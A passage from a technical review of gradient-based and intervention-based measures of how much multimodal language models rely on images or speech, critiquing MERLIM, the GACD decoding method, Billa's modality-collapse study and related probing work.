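A design called merge, which adds the image only after the recurrent network has processed the text, had the largest gradients for the previous word on two of the three datasets. These were similar in size to those of a model given no images. Merge also had the second-largest image gradient, so a large text gradient does not require a small image gradient. Reporting each input's share of the total gradient would hide this, because one share can rise only if another falls.

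### Shares for the image, the question and the answer

Villa, León Alcázar and colleagues (2023) computed such shares for larger models in *Behind the Magic, MERLIM*. MERLIM is a benchmark for *hallucinations*, which here means statements about objects that aren't in the picture. Its main test is whether a model still mentions an object after it has been removed from a photograph. In a supplementary analysis, Villa and colleagues differentiated the largest logit at each step of an answer with respect to all the input tokens, then calculated the proportions of the total gradient that belonged to the image, the question and the answer so far. They don't specify a norm.

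They analysed LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two models that connect a visual encoder to a language model. The table gives their averages, first for all tokens and then for the top ten image and question tokens. (The rows add up to slightly more than 100%.)

| Model | Tokens included | Image | Question | Earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 575 image, 52 question | 27.7% | 44.8% | 28.7% |
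| LLaVA-1.5 | top 10 of each | 11.5% | 53.3% | 36.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 32 image, 10 question | 24.9% | 47.5% | 29.0% |
| InstructBLIP | top 10 of each | 20.0% | 52.0% | 29.4% |

Villa and colleagues conclude that the models prioritise text over the image, and that this leads to hallucinations. They also report that in InstructBLIP, 10 of about 30 visual tokens accounted for nearly 73% of the visual gradient, which they think makes it hard for the model to use specific visual information.

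The shares are weak evidence for these conclusions. A question should strongly influence its answer. If "List the objects in the image" is replaced with "What colour is the car?", even a model that relies completely on the picture should answer differently. Language bias means giving an answer the picture doesn't support, and a large question gradient can occur whether the model uses the picture well or badly. A concentrated visual gradient doesn't imply that the model neglects the picture either, since a few visual tokens may be enough to identify an object. The test with removed objects is better evidence of language bias, because the correct answer changes with the picture.

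The image share also depends heavily on the number of tokens. LLaVA-1.5's image share falls from 28% to 11% when only the top ten tokens of each kind are counted. Its average question token has about 18 times the gradient of its average image token, but the model has 11 times as many image tokens as question tokens. In InstructBLIP, the average question token has about six times the gradient of the average image token.

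### Using the gradients to change the answer

The token influence method of Wang and colleagues is part of GACD (Gradient-based Influence-Aware Constrained Decoding), a procedure they presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. GACD measures the image's influence as a model generates text and, if that influence is too low, adjusts the scores of the possible next tokens without retraining the model.

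It starts from a first-order Taylor expansion of the logits. Write $t^v_s$ for the visual tokens, $t^p_n$ for the tokens of the prompt (the user's question or instruction) and $y_i$ for the tokens written so far. Near the current input, the logits at the next step are approximately

$$z \approx \sum_s g^v_s\, t^v_s + \sum_n g^p_n\, t^p_n + \sum_i g^y_i\, y_i + \text{constant},$$

where each $g$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to one token. The influence of a token is the L1 norm of its $g$, the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives. Adding these norms within each group gives three totals:

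$$I^v = \sum_s \lVert g^v_s \rVert_1, \qquad I^p = \sum_n \lVert g^p_n \rVert_1, \qquad I^y = \sum_i \lVert g^y_i \rVert_1.$$

The definition covers all the logits, but Wang and colleagues also describe the totals as contributions to the logit of the next token alone. They appear to differentiate only that logit, since GACD roughly doubles the time for a yes-or-no question, from 191 to 385 milliseconds, while the full set would take a backward pass for each of tens of thousands of logits. A change shared by all the logits can alter the totals without affecting any probability, as in the linear classifier.

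The expansion multiplies each derivative by the token's value, but the influence omits that value. Suppose a visual token has length 10 and a gradient of length 0.1, while a text token has length 1 and a gradient of length 1, and each gradient points in the same direction as its token. Both tokens contribute 1 to the expansion, but the text token's gradient is ten times as long. So the totals measure sensitivity to equal small changes in the tokens, not how much each token contributes to the logit.

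GACD then uses *contrastive decoding*, which compares the model's logits with those from a second run that lacks some of the input. In the simplest case the second run has no image. If $z$ denotes the original logits and $\tilde z$ those from the second run, the adjusted logits are

$$\hat z = (1+\alpha)\, z - \alpha\, \tilde z.$$

Suppose a picture shows empty glasses, and the logit for "beer" is 5 with the picture and 6 without it, while the logit for "glass" is 4.5 with the picture and 3 without it. The ordinary model would choose "beer". With $\alpha = 1$, the scores become 4 for "beer" and 6 for "glass", so the model chooses "glass" instead.

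Earlier contrastive methods need experiments to tune their settings. GACD instead calculates $\alpha$ at each step from the gradient totals. Let $I^t$ be the larger of $I^p$ and $I^y$, and $\tilde I^t$ the matching total in the second run. Wang and colleagues choose $\alpha$ to make the image's influence equal to the text's after the adjustment. Without an image in the second run, this means

$$(1+\alpha)\, I^v = (1+\alpha)\, I^t - \alpha\, \tilde I^t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha = \frac{I^t - I^v}{I^v + \tilde I^t - I^t}.$$

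If $I^v = 3$, $I^t = 5$ and $\tilde I^t = 4$, then $\alpha = 1$ and both sides equal 6. If the image already has more influence than the text, $\alpha$ is zero and the model's output doesn't change.

The left side of the equation is exact, but the right side subtracts the norms of two gradients when it should take the norm of their difference. In the example, the text's true influence after the adjustment could be anywhere from 6 to 14, depending on how closely the gradients in the two runs align. The equation therefore gives only the minimum influence of the text, and the image may still have less influence than the text.

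Wang and colleagues describe GACD as strengthening the image only when its share is below 50%, which is correct for the first token of an answer. For later tokens, the method compares the image's share with the larger of the prompt's and the earlier output's shares, not their sum. It therefore makes no adjustment if the shares are 40% for the image, 35% for the prompt and 25% for the earlier output.

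When the next word is a noun, GACD also tries to stop the model from naming an object because it often appears with one already mentioned. For every noun already written, it finds the visual token that most influenced that noun and keeps those tokens in the second run, so the subtraction weakens their effect along with the text's. Wang and colleagues motivate this with 200 photographs that contained either a chair or a table, but not both. mPLUG-Owl2, another model of this type, mentioned the missing object in 47 cases (23.5%). In 15 of those 47 (31.9%), the same visual token had the most influence on both words.

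Finally, an early stopping rule computes the image's share, $I^v/(I^v + I^p + I^y)$, at the token after an end-of-sequence marker. If the share is below a model-specific threshold, the answer ends there.

### Results

They tested GACD on several benchmarks. AMBER's overall score is the average of two percentages: the proportion of objects in the model's captions that are really in the picture, and the model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on yes-or-no questions. POPE consists of questions about whether particular objects are present, and its adversarial version includes questions about absent objects that often occur alongside those in the picture. For LLaVA-QA90, GPT-4V graded the accuracy of longer answers out of ten.

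| Model | AMBER score | POPE adversarial accuracy | LLaVA-QA90 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 83.5 → 90.2 | 80.9% → 83.5% | 3.23 → 6.20 |
| InstructBLIP | 86.5 → 88.1 | 79.8% → 82.5% | 3.84 → 6.28 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 84.0 → 89.6 | 72.5% → 84.2% | 4.07 → 6.69 |
| InternVL2 | 90.0 → 90.3 | 85.8% → 85.8% | not reported |

The AMBER score rose by 0.7 points for LLaVA-1.6 and by 1.0 for Qwen2-VL, both newer models. The largest gain, 6.7 points for LLaVA-1.5, needs checking because the model's accuracy, precision, recall and F1 on the yes-or-no questions are identical to those that Wang and colleagues list for LLaVA-1.6 without GACD. This looks like a copying error. Better captions account for only 1.1 of the 6.7 points.

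The gains on POPE were smaller with other pictures and questions. On two further sets of pictures, LLaVA-1.5 never gained more than 0.4 points of accuracy. Differences in set-up can change accuracy by more than this. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) reports 76.0% for unmodified LLaVA-1.5 on the adversarial questions, almost five points below the baseline in the table.

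Increasing the influence of the image improved some visual skills and worsened others. On MMBench, a broad test of multimodal models, LLaVA-1.5's score for coarse perception rose from 68.5 to 73.2, but its score for perceiving fine details of single objects fell from 69.6 to 62.6, and its overall score fell slightly. mPLUG-Owl2 showed the same pattern for perception, although its overall score rose. If the image's low influence were the main reason for these models' visual errors, their perception of detail should have improved too.

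In mPLUG-Owl2, punctuation and word endings had a low image share and object names had a higher one, at least early in the answer. This agrees well with Tanti's older work. The two studies used very different models, differentiated different outputs and combined the derivatives differently, so the contrast between nouns and other words probably doesn't depend on those choices.

### Whether the gradients cause the improvement

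GACD estimates influence and also uses contrastive decoding and early stopping. Contrastive decoding can reduce hallucinations without gradients. Wang and colleagues added the parts one at a time and measured the percentage of captions that mentioned at least one absent object. The last row shows M3ID, an earlier contrastive method, for comparison.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | mPLUG-Owl2 |
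|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 48.8% | 57.8% | 59.2% |
| Image amplified | 46.4% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| Object grouping added | 46.2% | 53.2% | 52.3% |
| Early stopping added | 41.0% | 47.4% | 45.0% |
| M3ID | 44.5% | 57.3% | 52.4% |

Early stopping accounts for between half and two thirds of the improvement. It also shortened the average caption by 10 to 12 tokens and made the models mention fewer of the objects that were present. Shorter captions have fewer opportunities for mistakes, so a fair control would cut captions to the same length without using gradients, but Wang and colleagues did not include one. They report that early stopping affected only 8.7% of LLaVA-1.5's captions and shortened those by 0.7 tokens on average, which is hard to reconcile with the fall from 95.5 to 85.0 tokens in their main comparison.

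Without early stopping, GACD did much better than M3ID on InstructBLIP, equally well on mPLUG-Owl2 and worse on LLaVA-1.5. The LLaVA-1.5 result slightly understates GACD's performance, because its captions were about ten tokens longer than M3ID's and a smaller proportion of the objects they mentioned were absent from the image (11.3% against 12.1%). Amplifying the image's influence also made all three models mention slightly more of the objects that were present, so at that stage they weren't just describing less of the image.

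One could test whether the gradients help by keeping the contrastive decoding and replacing the calculated $\alpha$ with a constant. A stricter test would shuffle the calculated values among examples, which would preserve their distribution but break their link to the inputs. Wang and colleagues report neither test, but three of their other experiments give some indication.

LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE was 83.4% or 83.5% for every maximum allowed $\alpha$ from 1 to 6. Either the calculated values seldom exceed 1, or it makes no difference when they do. The maximum matters somewhat more for captions, where lowering it from 3 to 1 raised the proportion mentioning an object absent from the image from 41.0% to 44.0%.

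They also tried other norms on the adversarial POPE questions. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the gradient, and the L∞ norm is its largest entry in absolute value.

| Norm for each token | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No GACD | 80.9% | 79.8% | 72.5% |
| L1 | 83.5% | 82.5% | 84.2% |
| L2 | 83.2% | 79.5% | 83.2% |
| L∞ | 83.4% | 82.1% | 80.8% |

The choice of norm used to estimate influence affects the results for some models. InstructBLIP gains nothing with L2, and mPLUG-Owl2's gain falls from 11.7 points with L1 to 8.3 with L∞, its worst norm. LLaVA-1.5 hardly changes. Much of the benefit on POPE therefore remains when influence is estimated rather differently. L1 gave the best results for all three models, though its lead on LLaVA-1.5 is only 0.1 points, and Wang and colleagues offer an intuition for it rather than a derivation. None of the three versions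 squares the norms before adding them, so this experiment doesn't test $S_m$.

Replacing the plain gradient with a form of integrated gradients lowered the result on mPLUG-Owl2 from 84.2% to 83.4% and took about 50 times as long. This suggests either that saturation is not a serious problem for these logits or that the decoding works despite errors in the estimate.

The InternVL2 results are the best argument for the adaptive weight. The model's image share on POPE was already above 50%, so GACD left its accuracy at 85.8%, while the contrastive methods VCD and M3ID lowered it to 83.2% and 83.5%. The rule switches off when the image share is high, so it would have produced no gain whether or not a high share makes a model accurate. Wang and colleagues nevertheless see the small gain on InternVL2 as support for that idea.

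### How the norm and the number of tokens decide the result

Suppose a model receives 100 image tokens, each with a gradient of length 0.1, and 5 text tokens, each with a gradient of length 1. Whether it relies more on the image or on the text depends on how one combines these lengths.

| Way of combining the gradients | Image | Text | Image's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the lengths | 10 | 5 | 67% |
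| Sum of the squared lengths | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Average length per token | 0.1 | 1 | 9% |

A rule like GACD's would make no adjustment to this model if it summed the gradient lengths, but would increase the image's influence if it summed their squares. Squaring reduces the contribution of many small gradients relative to a few large ones, and models usually process many more image tokens than question tokens.

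The two sums describe different kinds of change. The sum of lengths describes the worst coordinated change. If every token moves a small distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the output most, the image tokens together raise it by $10\epsilon$ and the text tokens by $5\epsilon$. $S_m$ has its exact interpretation when every coordinate of every token receives independent noise of variance $t$. The image then adds $t$ to the variance of the output and the text adds $5t$. Real changes to a photograph probably lie between these cases, because swapping a dog for a cat alters many visual tokens together, but not all in the worst direction. The covariance matrix in the linear regression accounted for such joint changes.

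The L1 norm describes a different worst case, in which each coordinate can move by at most $\epsilon$. For gradients of the same length (L2 norm), it depends on how the gradient is spread over the coordinates. For a token with 4,096 coordinates, the L1 norm is 64 times the L2 norm if all entries have the same magnitude, and equal to it if only one entry is nonzero. So if one image token and one text token have gradients of the same length, either could still account for nearly all of their combined L1 norm.

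The choice between summed and squared gradient lengths can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose that the shares in MERLIM come from summed lengths and that the gradient is spread evenly within each group of tokens. Counting only the image and the question, the image share is 38% for LLaVA-1.5 and 34% for InstructBLIP. With squared lengths, these shares become 3% and 8%, so InstructBLIP appears to rely more on the image. However, ten tokens hold 73% of InstructBLIP's visual gradient. Accounting for this raises its image share to about 13%, because squaring gives extra weight to concentrated gradients.

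Changing the number of tokens can alter the image's share even when the model uses the same visual information. If a model averages its visual tokens and a new encoder produces four times as many, each gradient becomes a quarter as long. The example above would then have 400 image tokens with gradients of length 0.025. The sum of lengths would still be 10, but the sum of squares would fall from 1 to 0.25, and the image's share from 17% to 5%. Summing lengths doesn't fix a similar problem with text, because every word the model writes adds a token to the text group. The image's share can therefore fall in a long answer even if the image gradient stays the same.

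Visual and text tokens also differ in scale. *LatentLens* (2026) found that visual tokens were longer vectors than text tokens in all nine combinations of three language models and three visual encoders it tested, often by a factor of 10 to 100. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) examines the consequences in *pre-norm* models, which rescale each vector to a standard length before a layer processes it. If a visual token becomes ten times longer without changing direction, the rescaled vector stays the same, but the gradient with respect to the original token becomes ten times smaller. This is only approximate for a whole network, because each layer also adds its output to the unrescaled vector. The visual gradient may therefore be small only because the visual tokens are long.

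If the image tokens in the example are ten times as long as the text tokens, multiplying each gradient by the length of its token raises the image's share to 95%, with or without squaring the products. *Integrated gradients* similarly multiply by the distance from the baseline. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* calculates its shares by first adding the attributions of each token's coordinates, so that positive and negative ones can cancel, and then adding the absolute values of the token totals. This removes much of the dependence on scale, but the share still depends on how the visual information is divided among tokens.

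### Comparing shares between models

GACD's early stopping thresholds show that a given share means little unless you know the model. Wang and colleagues chose 2.5% for mPLUG-Owl2, 7% for both LLaVA models, 10% for InternVL2 and 25% for InstructBLIP. They searched a different range for each model and picked values that balanced hallucinations against the number of real objects mentioned. For the three models in the comparison of GACD's parts, they chose the thresholds using the same caption results they report, so early stopping may help somewhat less on new pictures.

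Small changes to the threshold had large effects. Raising LLaVA-1.5's threshold from 6% to 9% reduced the proportion of captions that mentioned an object absent from the image from 45.6% to 31.4%, and the average caption length from 92 to 64 tokens. Applying InstructBLIP's 25% threshold to LLaVA-1.5 would probably cut most of its captions very short.

If the image share measured reliance on a common scale, one might expect similar thresholds to work for every model. The tenfold range in thresholds doesn't rule out a common scale, because the models may differ in how much visual information they need and how readily they hallucinate. But a share of 10% alone doesn't show that a model is neglecting the picture, since it is four times the level at which GACD stops the answer for mPLUG-Owl2 and less than half the level for InstructBLIP. The number of visual tokens doesn't explain these differences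 in any simple way, because InstructBLIP has far fewer than LLaVA-1.5 and a higher threshold.

The order of the models also depends on the task. LLaVA-1.5 had the lowest image share on POPE, followed by mPLUG-Owl2, but mPLUG-Owl2 ranked well below LLaVA-1.5 by the caption thresholds. For POPE, Wang and colleagues write in the main text that every model except InternVL2 relies more on the prompt than on the image, but in the supplement they report image shares of 60% to 100% and conclude that the image mostly determines the answer.

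Allouche and Keshet use *layer-wise relevance propagation* instead of gradient norms. This method starts from the chosen token's logit and works backward through the network, dividing the logit at each layer among the inputs according to their contributions while keeping the total constant. On 100 POPE-style questions, the image received 10% of the relevance in LLaVA-1.5, 41% in Qwen-VL-Chat and 43% in Qwen2.5-VL. MERLIM's gradient share for LLaVA-1.5 was 28%, although on a different task.

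Allouche and Keshet then adjusted LLaVA-1.5's internal vectors while it was answering, to increase the relevance of the image. Its image share rose from 10% to 17%, and its average accuracy on POPE rose from 79.8% to 87.9%. In a separate test on captions, the adjustment reduced the proportion that mentioned an object not in the image from 52.0% to 42.7%. Unmodified Qwen-VL-Chat had a similar rate of 46.0%, although its image share of 41% was more than twice that of the adjusted LLaVA-1.5.

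## Speech and image signals that move the output without helping it

An input can strongly affect a model's output without improving it. In *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, Billa (2026) found signs of this in language models that receive encoded speech or images but learned most of their behaviour from text. Removing some of the variation in the encoded input left the loss about the same or lower, even though the gradients for that variation were as large as those for the rest.

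### Sorting the variation in speech and images

The five models in the study share a design. An encoder turns a recording or picture into vectors, a small network called the *adapter* maps these into the language model's vector space, and the language model (the *decoder*) produces text. Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio take speech, while LLaVA-1.5 and two versions of Prismatic take images.

At the adapter's output, Billa finds the principal directions of variation, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. Let $u_k$ be one such direction, with length 1, and $\lambda_k$ the variance of the speech or image vectors along it. The alignment score compares this with the variance of text vectors in the same direction:

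$$\rho_k = \frac{u_k^\top \Sigma_T\, u_k}{\lambda_k},$$

where $\Sigma_T$ is the covariance matrix of the text vectors. Billa calls a direction *modality-specific* if the score is below 0.5 and *text-aligned* otherwise. In Qwen2-Audio, only 5 of the top 100 directions are modality-specific, but they contain 97.6% of the variance.

The score only compares amounts of variation. If text has a variance of 1 along some direction and speech has a variance of 10, the direction counts as modality-specific even if both vary there for the same reason, such as which word comes next. Multiplying all the speech vectors by 10 would divide every score by 100. So a direction labeled modality-specific doesn't necessarily carry the speaker's voice or emotion.

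### Equal gradients, unequal usefulness

Billa estimates the decoder's sensitivity over 1,000 examples, using the length of the gradient of the target token's log-probability with respect to the input vectors. This measure is close to $S_m$ with observed outputs, except that the length is not squared. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, the average length is 9.08 for Ultravox and 0.49 for Qwen2-Audio.

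That 19-fold difference comes mostly from the scale of the two models' vectors. Qwen2-Audio's vectors are spread over a region 12 times as wide as Ultravox's, and multiplying each gradient by the width of its model's region leaves Ultravox only 1.6 times as sensitive as Qwen2-Audio. On CREMA-D, the clips of actors expressing emotions, the same adjustment makes Qwen2-Audio the more sensitive model.

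Comparing directions within one model avoids this problem. Billa measured the size of the loss gradient along each direction, and the mean for text-aligned directions was 0.94 times the mean for modality-specific ones. The rank correlation between gradient size and alignment was 0.11 (p = 0.28), so there was no clear relationship. At least in this model, which Billa doesn't name, the decoder responded about equally to small changes along both kinds of direction.

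The ablations measure something else. Billa deleted the part of each vector that lay along a chosen set of directions,

$$z' = z - \sum_{k} (z^\top u_k)\, u_k,$$

and recorded the change in the model's loss on 200 examples. The table gives this change, with the share of variance removed in brackets. A negative change is an improvement.

| Model | Modality-specific | Text-aligned | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
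| Ultravox, 11 directions | −1.4% (63.6%) | −0.3% (29.4%) | +0.3% (2.8%) |
| Qwen2-Audio, 5 directions | −0.1% (97.6%) | +1.0% (1.8%) | +0.2% (0.1%) |
| Prismatic with DINOv2, 53 directions (47 text-aligned) | −11.1% (71.0%) | −0.07% (29.0%) | −5.1% (39.1%) |
| Prismatic with SigLIP, 14 directions | −0.5% (24.6%) | −0.7% (36.2%) | −0.2% (10.6%) |

In Qwen2-Audio, deleting nearly all the variance improved the loss by only 0.1%, which is too small to mean much on 200 examples. Deleting 1.8% of the variance in text-aligned directions raised the loss by 1.0%. The 11.1% improvement for Prismatic with DINOv2 is far too large to be chance (t = −25.2). A random choice of 53 directions in that model would include about 28 modality-specific ones, which fits an improvement about half as large.

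Text-aligned directions weren't always useful, though. Deleting them raised the loss only in Qwen2-Audio, and in Prismatic with SigLIP, deleting them helped slightly more than deleting modality-specific directions.

An improvement of 11.1% is surprising, because the adapter could have learned to cancel those directions during training. The reference text in the test may differ from the text the model learned to produce, which could explain the improvement. Deleting a direction removes its average value as well as the variation around it, so part of the effect could come from shifting every input by the same amount. Replacing each component with its average instead of deleting it would rule that out.

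### Why squaring hides the difference

The flat-price regression can produce the same pattern. Suppose the photograph supplies two independent numbers, each with variance 1. $v_1$ measures the condition of the flat, and $v_2$ is the camera's exposure, which has nothing to do with the price. The true price is $v_1$ plus noise of variance 1, but the model predicts $v_1 + v_2$ with the same noise variance. A regression fitted to these prices would give $v_2$ a weight of zero. The model's weight of 1 on $v_2$ represents a response that a language model learned from text and still applies to images.

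Both $v_1$ and $v_2$ have a sensitivity of 1, with or without the variance correction. But setting $v_2$ to zero lowers the average loss by 0.5 nats, while setting $v_1$ to zero raises it by 0.5 nats. The squared gradient measures how steeply the log-likelihood changes, not whether the input moves the prediction towards the correct answer. Using observed prices doesn't fix this, because the gradient for each number is then the residual, so the two gradients are equal on every example.

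Keeping the gradient's sign identifies the harmful input but can't distinguish the helpful one from an unused one. If we multiply each number by its gradient, using observed prices, and average over examples, the result for $v_2$ is −1, so shrinking $v_2$ would improve the predictions. The result for $v_1$ is zero, because the model already gives $v_1$ its best weight and small changes to that weight have no first-order effect. An input that the model ignored would also score zero.

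### How far the input moves

A gradient measures how much the output changes per unit of change in the input, but real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. If the near-equality of gradients holds across the top 100 directions of Qwen2-Audio, the five modality-specific directions account for about 5% of the total squared gradient. Multiplying each squared gradient by the variance along its direction, as in the linear regression, raises their share to about 98%. This weighted share describes the differences between real recordings, whereas the unweighted share describes equal noise in every direction.

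By the weighted measure, the five modality-specific directions should move the output about 54 times as much as the five text-aligned ones. Yet deleting the modality-specific directions barely changed the average loss. The output may have moved a great deal, improving on some recordings and worsening on others, or it may have moved less than predicted because the response leveled off over such a large change. Billa reports only the change in loss, which can't distinguish between these explanations. The KL divergence between the outputs before and after the deletion would measure how far the output moved.

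*AROMA* (Zhang, 2026) describes a case where a model's output was most sensitive to dimensions that made up little of a signal's length. The study examined how Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct counts objects in pictures, using one attention head, a component that passes image information to the text. Zhang differentiated the model's expected count, not its log-likelihood, with respect to the head's output. Four of that output's 128 dimensions accounted for 89.8% of the squared gradient but typically only 9.5% of the output's squared length.

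Zhang then tried to correct the model's counts by scaling the part of the output in those four dimensions. This gave only 33.2% accuracy on a development set, because that part of the output was small. Moving the output in the same direction by the distance that scaling the whole head would have moved it gave 52.5%, and scaling the whole head gave 51.0%. This head's gradient is extremely concentrated, so we also can't assume that the near-equality in Billa's test holds for other models or layers.

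### Information that is present but unused

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to predict some attribute, such as who is speaking. It tests whether the vectors contain that information. A gradient tests whether the output responds to a small change in the input, and deleting the information and measuring the change in loss tests whether the information helps.

Billa's probes show that information about the speaker remains through the final layer of the language model. Random guessing among the 40 LibriSpeech speakers would be right 2.5% of the time. A probe on Ultravox identified the speaker in 60.5% of cases at the adapter and 55.6% at the final layer. In Qwen2-Audio, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 58.9%. Between the adapter and the final layer, the accuracy of probes for word identity nearly doubled in both models.

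One model can hold more information about its input than another and use it less. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) asked models to describe the tone of recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles. In Qwen2-Audio, a probe recognised the style with about 78–80% accuracy throughout the language model, but the model's descriptions were right only 19.7% of the time, against 14.3% for guessing. In Qwen2.5-Omni, probe accuracy fell to about 74% by the last layer, but the descriptions were right 53.7% of the time. Qwen2.5-Omni recognised whispering in 94% of cases, compared with 1% for Qwen2-Audio. Koduru and colleagues consider the main reason to be that Qwen2.5-Omni was also trained to generate speech, but the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

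In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested whether answers respond to information that a probe can find. They used pairs of recordings in which the same speaker says the same sentence with different emotions. While the model processed one recording, they replaced part of its internal vector with the corresponding part from the other.

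Some directions in that vector directly affect the logits of the four answer options. Replacing the vector's component along those directions changed up to 36 percentage points more answers than replacing a random component of the same dimension. A probe could also read emotion information from other directions, but replacing the component along those changed at most 2.1 points more answers than the random control across ten combinations of models and datasets.

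Even then, the response wasn't always zero. In one Qwen2-Audio test, swapping such directions in a middle layer shifted the logits towards the other emotion by 0.19, which was usually too little to change the answer. A squared gradient would reflect that shift, but a count of changed answers mostly would not.

Part of the gap between probes and answers arose simply because Qwen2-Audio tended to favour some options. On CREMA-D, it chose the correct emotion 70.3% of the time, while a probe on the full internal vector reached 95.9%. A classifier given only the relative logits of the four options reached 90.0%, so the logits already contained most of the information missing from the answers. When Peng and Nuchged corrected for each option's average popularity without using labels, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 13.9 points across all ten combinations.

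Probes can also exaggerate how much a model has perceived. In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models about film clips. Some questions contained a false detail, such as calling a maroon shirt blue. Seven models rejected at most 16.2% of the false visual details and 6.6% of the false audio ones, although probes detected the false questions with up to 86% accuracy. But a classifier given only the wording of the questions reached 73%. After Nguyen and colleagues removed the features that the text could predict, the probes' advantage on visual details was only 3 to 7 points.

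### Changing what the model uses

If a decoder responds badly to speech because it learned from text, training it on the missing task should help. Billa fine-tuned Ultravox to name the emotion in CREMA-D clips, using LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to an otherwise fixed network. On 1,002 held-out clips, accuracy rose from 17.3%, close to chance for six emotions, to 61.8%. An emotion probe's accuracy rose only from 55.7% to 63.2%, and a speaker probe's accuracy hardly changed. Most of the improvement therefore came from using emotion information that the model already encoded.

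The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain required new responses to the sound. The original model answered "neutral" to most clips, and fine-tuning may have partly corrected that bias, as Peng and Nuchged's adjustment did. Billa reports gradient norms only for the original models. Measuring the norms after fine-tuning would show whether sensitivity along the emotion directions rises when a model learns to use those directions.

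Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026) got large gains from a much smaller change in *Where Does the Sound Go?* They connected five audio encoders to a language model with four billion parameters and tested it with multiple-choice questions. On one music task, a probe reached 97% accuracy, while the model's answers reached only 14%. They then retrained only the rows of the output matrix that produce the logits for the answer letters, at most about 26,000 weights per task. Accuracy rose by 30 to 42 points on average, depending on the encoder. Applying LoRA to the language model's inner layers gave small and mixed gains.

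This suggests that the fault can lie in the last step from internal vectors to answers, whereas Billa recommends changing the decoder more broadly. But the comparison favours the output rows, because Jo and colleagues trained them on each test task and trained the LoRA matrices on a general mixture of transcription, captioning and emotion recognition. Retraining the rows with the internal vectors fixed also amounts to fitting a linear classifier, much like a probe. It confirms that a retrained output layer can use the information, but not that the original model responded to it.

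The choice of encoder also matters. The two Prismatic models use the same language model, type of adapter and training recipe, but one has DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, and the other has SigLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions. In the ablations, modality-specific directions held far more of the variance with DINOv2, and deleting them helped far more. Between the adapter and the final layer, the accuracy of a probe for the number of objects in an image rises by 3.4% in relative terms with DINOv2 and 8.2% with SigLIP.

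The average gradient is 2.8 times as long with SigLIP as with DINOv2, which Billa attributes to the decoder responding more readily to vectors that resemble text. Here, greater sensitivity goes with better use of the image, but SigLIP's vectors also cover a region less than half as wide, and adjusting for that reduces the ratio to 1.3. LLaVA doesn't fit the pattern well, because its encoder was also trained on captions, yet modality-specific directions hold 71.9% of the variance, as much as with DINOv2.

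### The bound and its limits

Billa connects sensitivity to lost information with a theorem. The *generalized mutual information* (GMI) is the amount of information about the target text that a decoder can extract when its way of scoring outputs is fixed. The theorem limits how much this can differ between text vectors and speech or image vectors:

$$|\mathrm{GMI}_{\text{speech or image}} - \mathrm{GMI}_{\text{text}}| \le \left(1 + e^{LD}\right) L\, W.$$

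$L$ is the decoder's sensitivity, which Billa estimates from the gradient norms. $D$ is the width of the region the vectors occupy. $W$ is the average distance between the two sets of vectors when they are matched as closely as possible.

The bound grows with the size of the gradient but doesn't depend on its sign, so it doesn't show whether a response helps. It is also extremely loose. For Ultravox on LibriSpeech, $LD$ is about 94, which makes the factor in brackets larger than $10^{40}$. A narrower estimate of $D$ reduces the factor to between about 20 and 1,100. Even the smallest of these, combined with LLaVA's $LW$ of 13.4, the lowest of the five models, allows a difference of 268 nats, while one token from LLaVA's vocabulary of 32,000 can carry at most 10.4 nats.

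Billa calls the bound "numerically loose" and uses the product $LW$ only to rank models by how much information they lose, but the ranking isn't reliable either. On LibriSpeech, the product is 162 for Ultravox and 19.1 for Qwen2-Audio, yet speaker-probe accuracy falls by 8% through Ultravox's language model and by 39% through Qwen2-Audio's. Prismatic also has a higher product with SigLIP than with DINOv2, even though it keeps more of the visual information with SigLIP. In Ultravox, the share of modality-specific variance did not predict which of four kinds of speech information declined most.

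All five models have 7 to 8 billion parameters. Billa argues that the theorem applies to models of any size because parameter count doesn't appear in it. But larger models may have different gradients and map speech and images closer to text. Billa leaves tests on models with 70 billion parameters to future work.

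## Checking gradients against blurring, removing and swapping the input

A gradient predicts the effect of a small change to an image. Researchers have to alter the image and run the model again to measure the effect of a large change. Billa did something similar by deleting directions from encoded speech and pictures. Several measures of reliance use such *finite interventions*, but they differ in how they alter the input and what they record.

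### Blurring the part a question asks about

The nearest relative of $S_m$ records how far the output distribution moves. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, calls it the *Visual Sensitivity Index* (VSI). Given the question "Is there a spoon in the image?", a parser picks out the word "spoon", one network draws a box around the spoon and another traces its outline. The software then blurs that region. If $x$ is the original picture, $x_\sigma$ the blurred one and $q$ the question, the index is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions:

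$$\mathrm{VSI} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, q)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid x_\sigma, q)\big).$$

Like $S_m$ with sampled outputs, it doesn't use the correct answer.

Zhang tested six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on three benchmarks: POPE, MMVP (which targets visual details that a common encoder misses) and HallusionBench (which includes charts and illusions). Depending on the model and benchmark, 40% to 97% of the examples had an index below 0.05 nats. Zhang concludes that the models often fail to use the picture.

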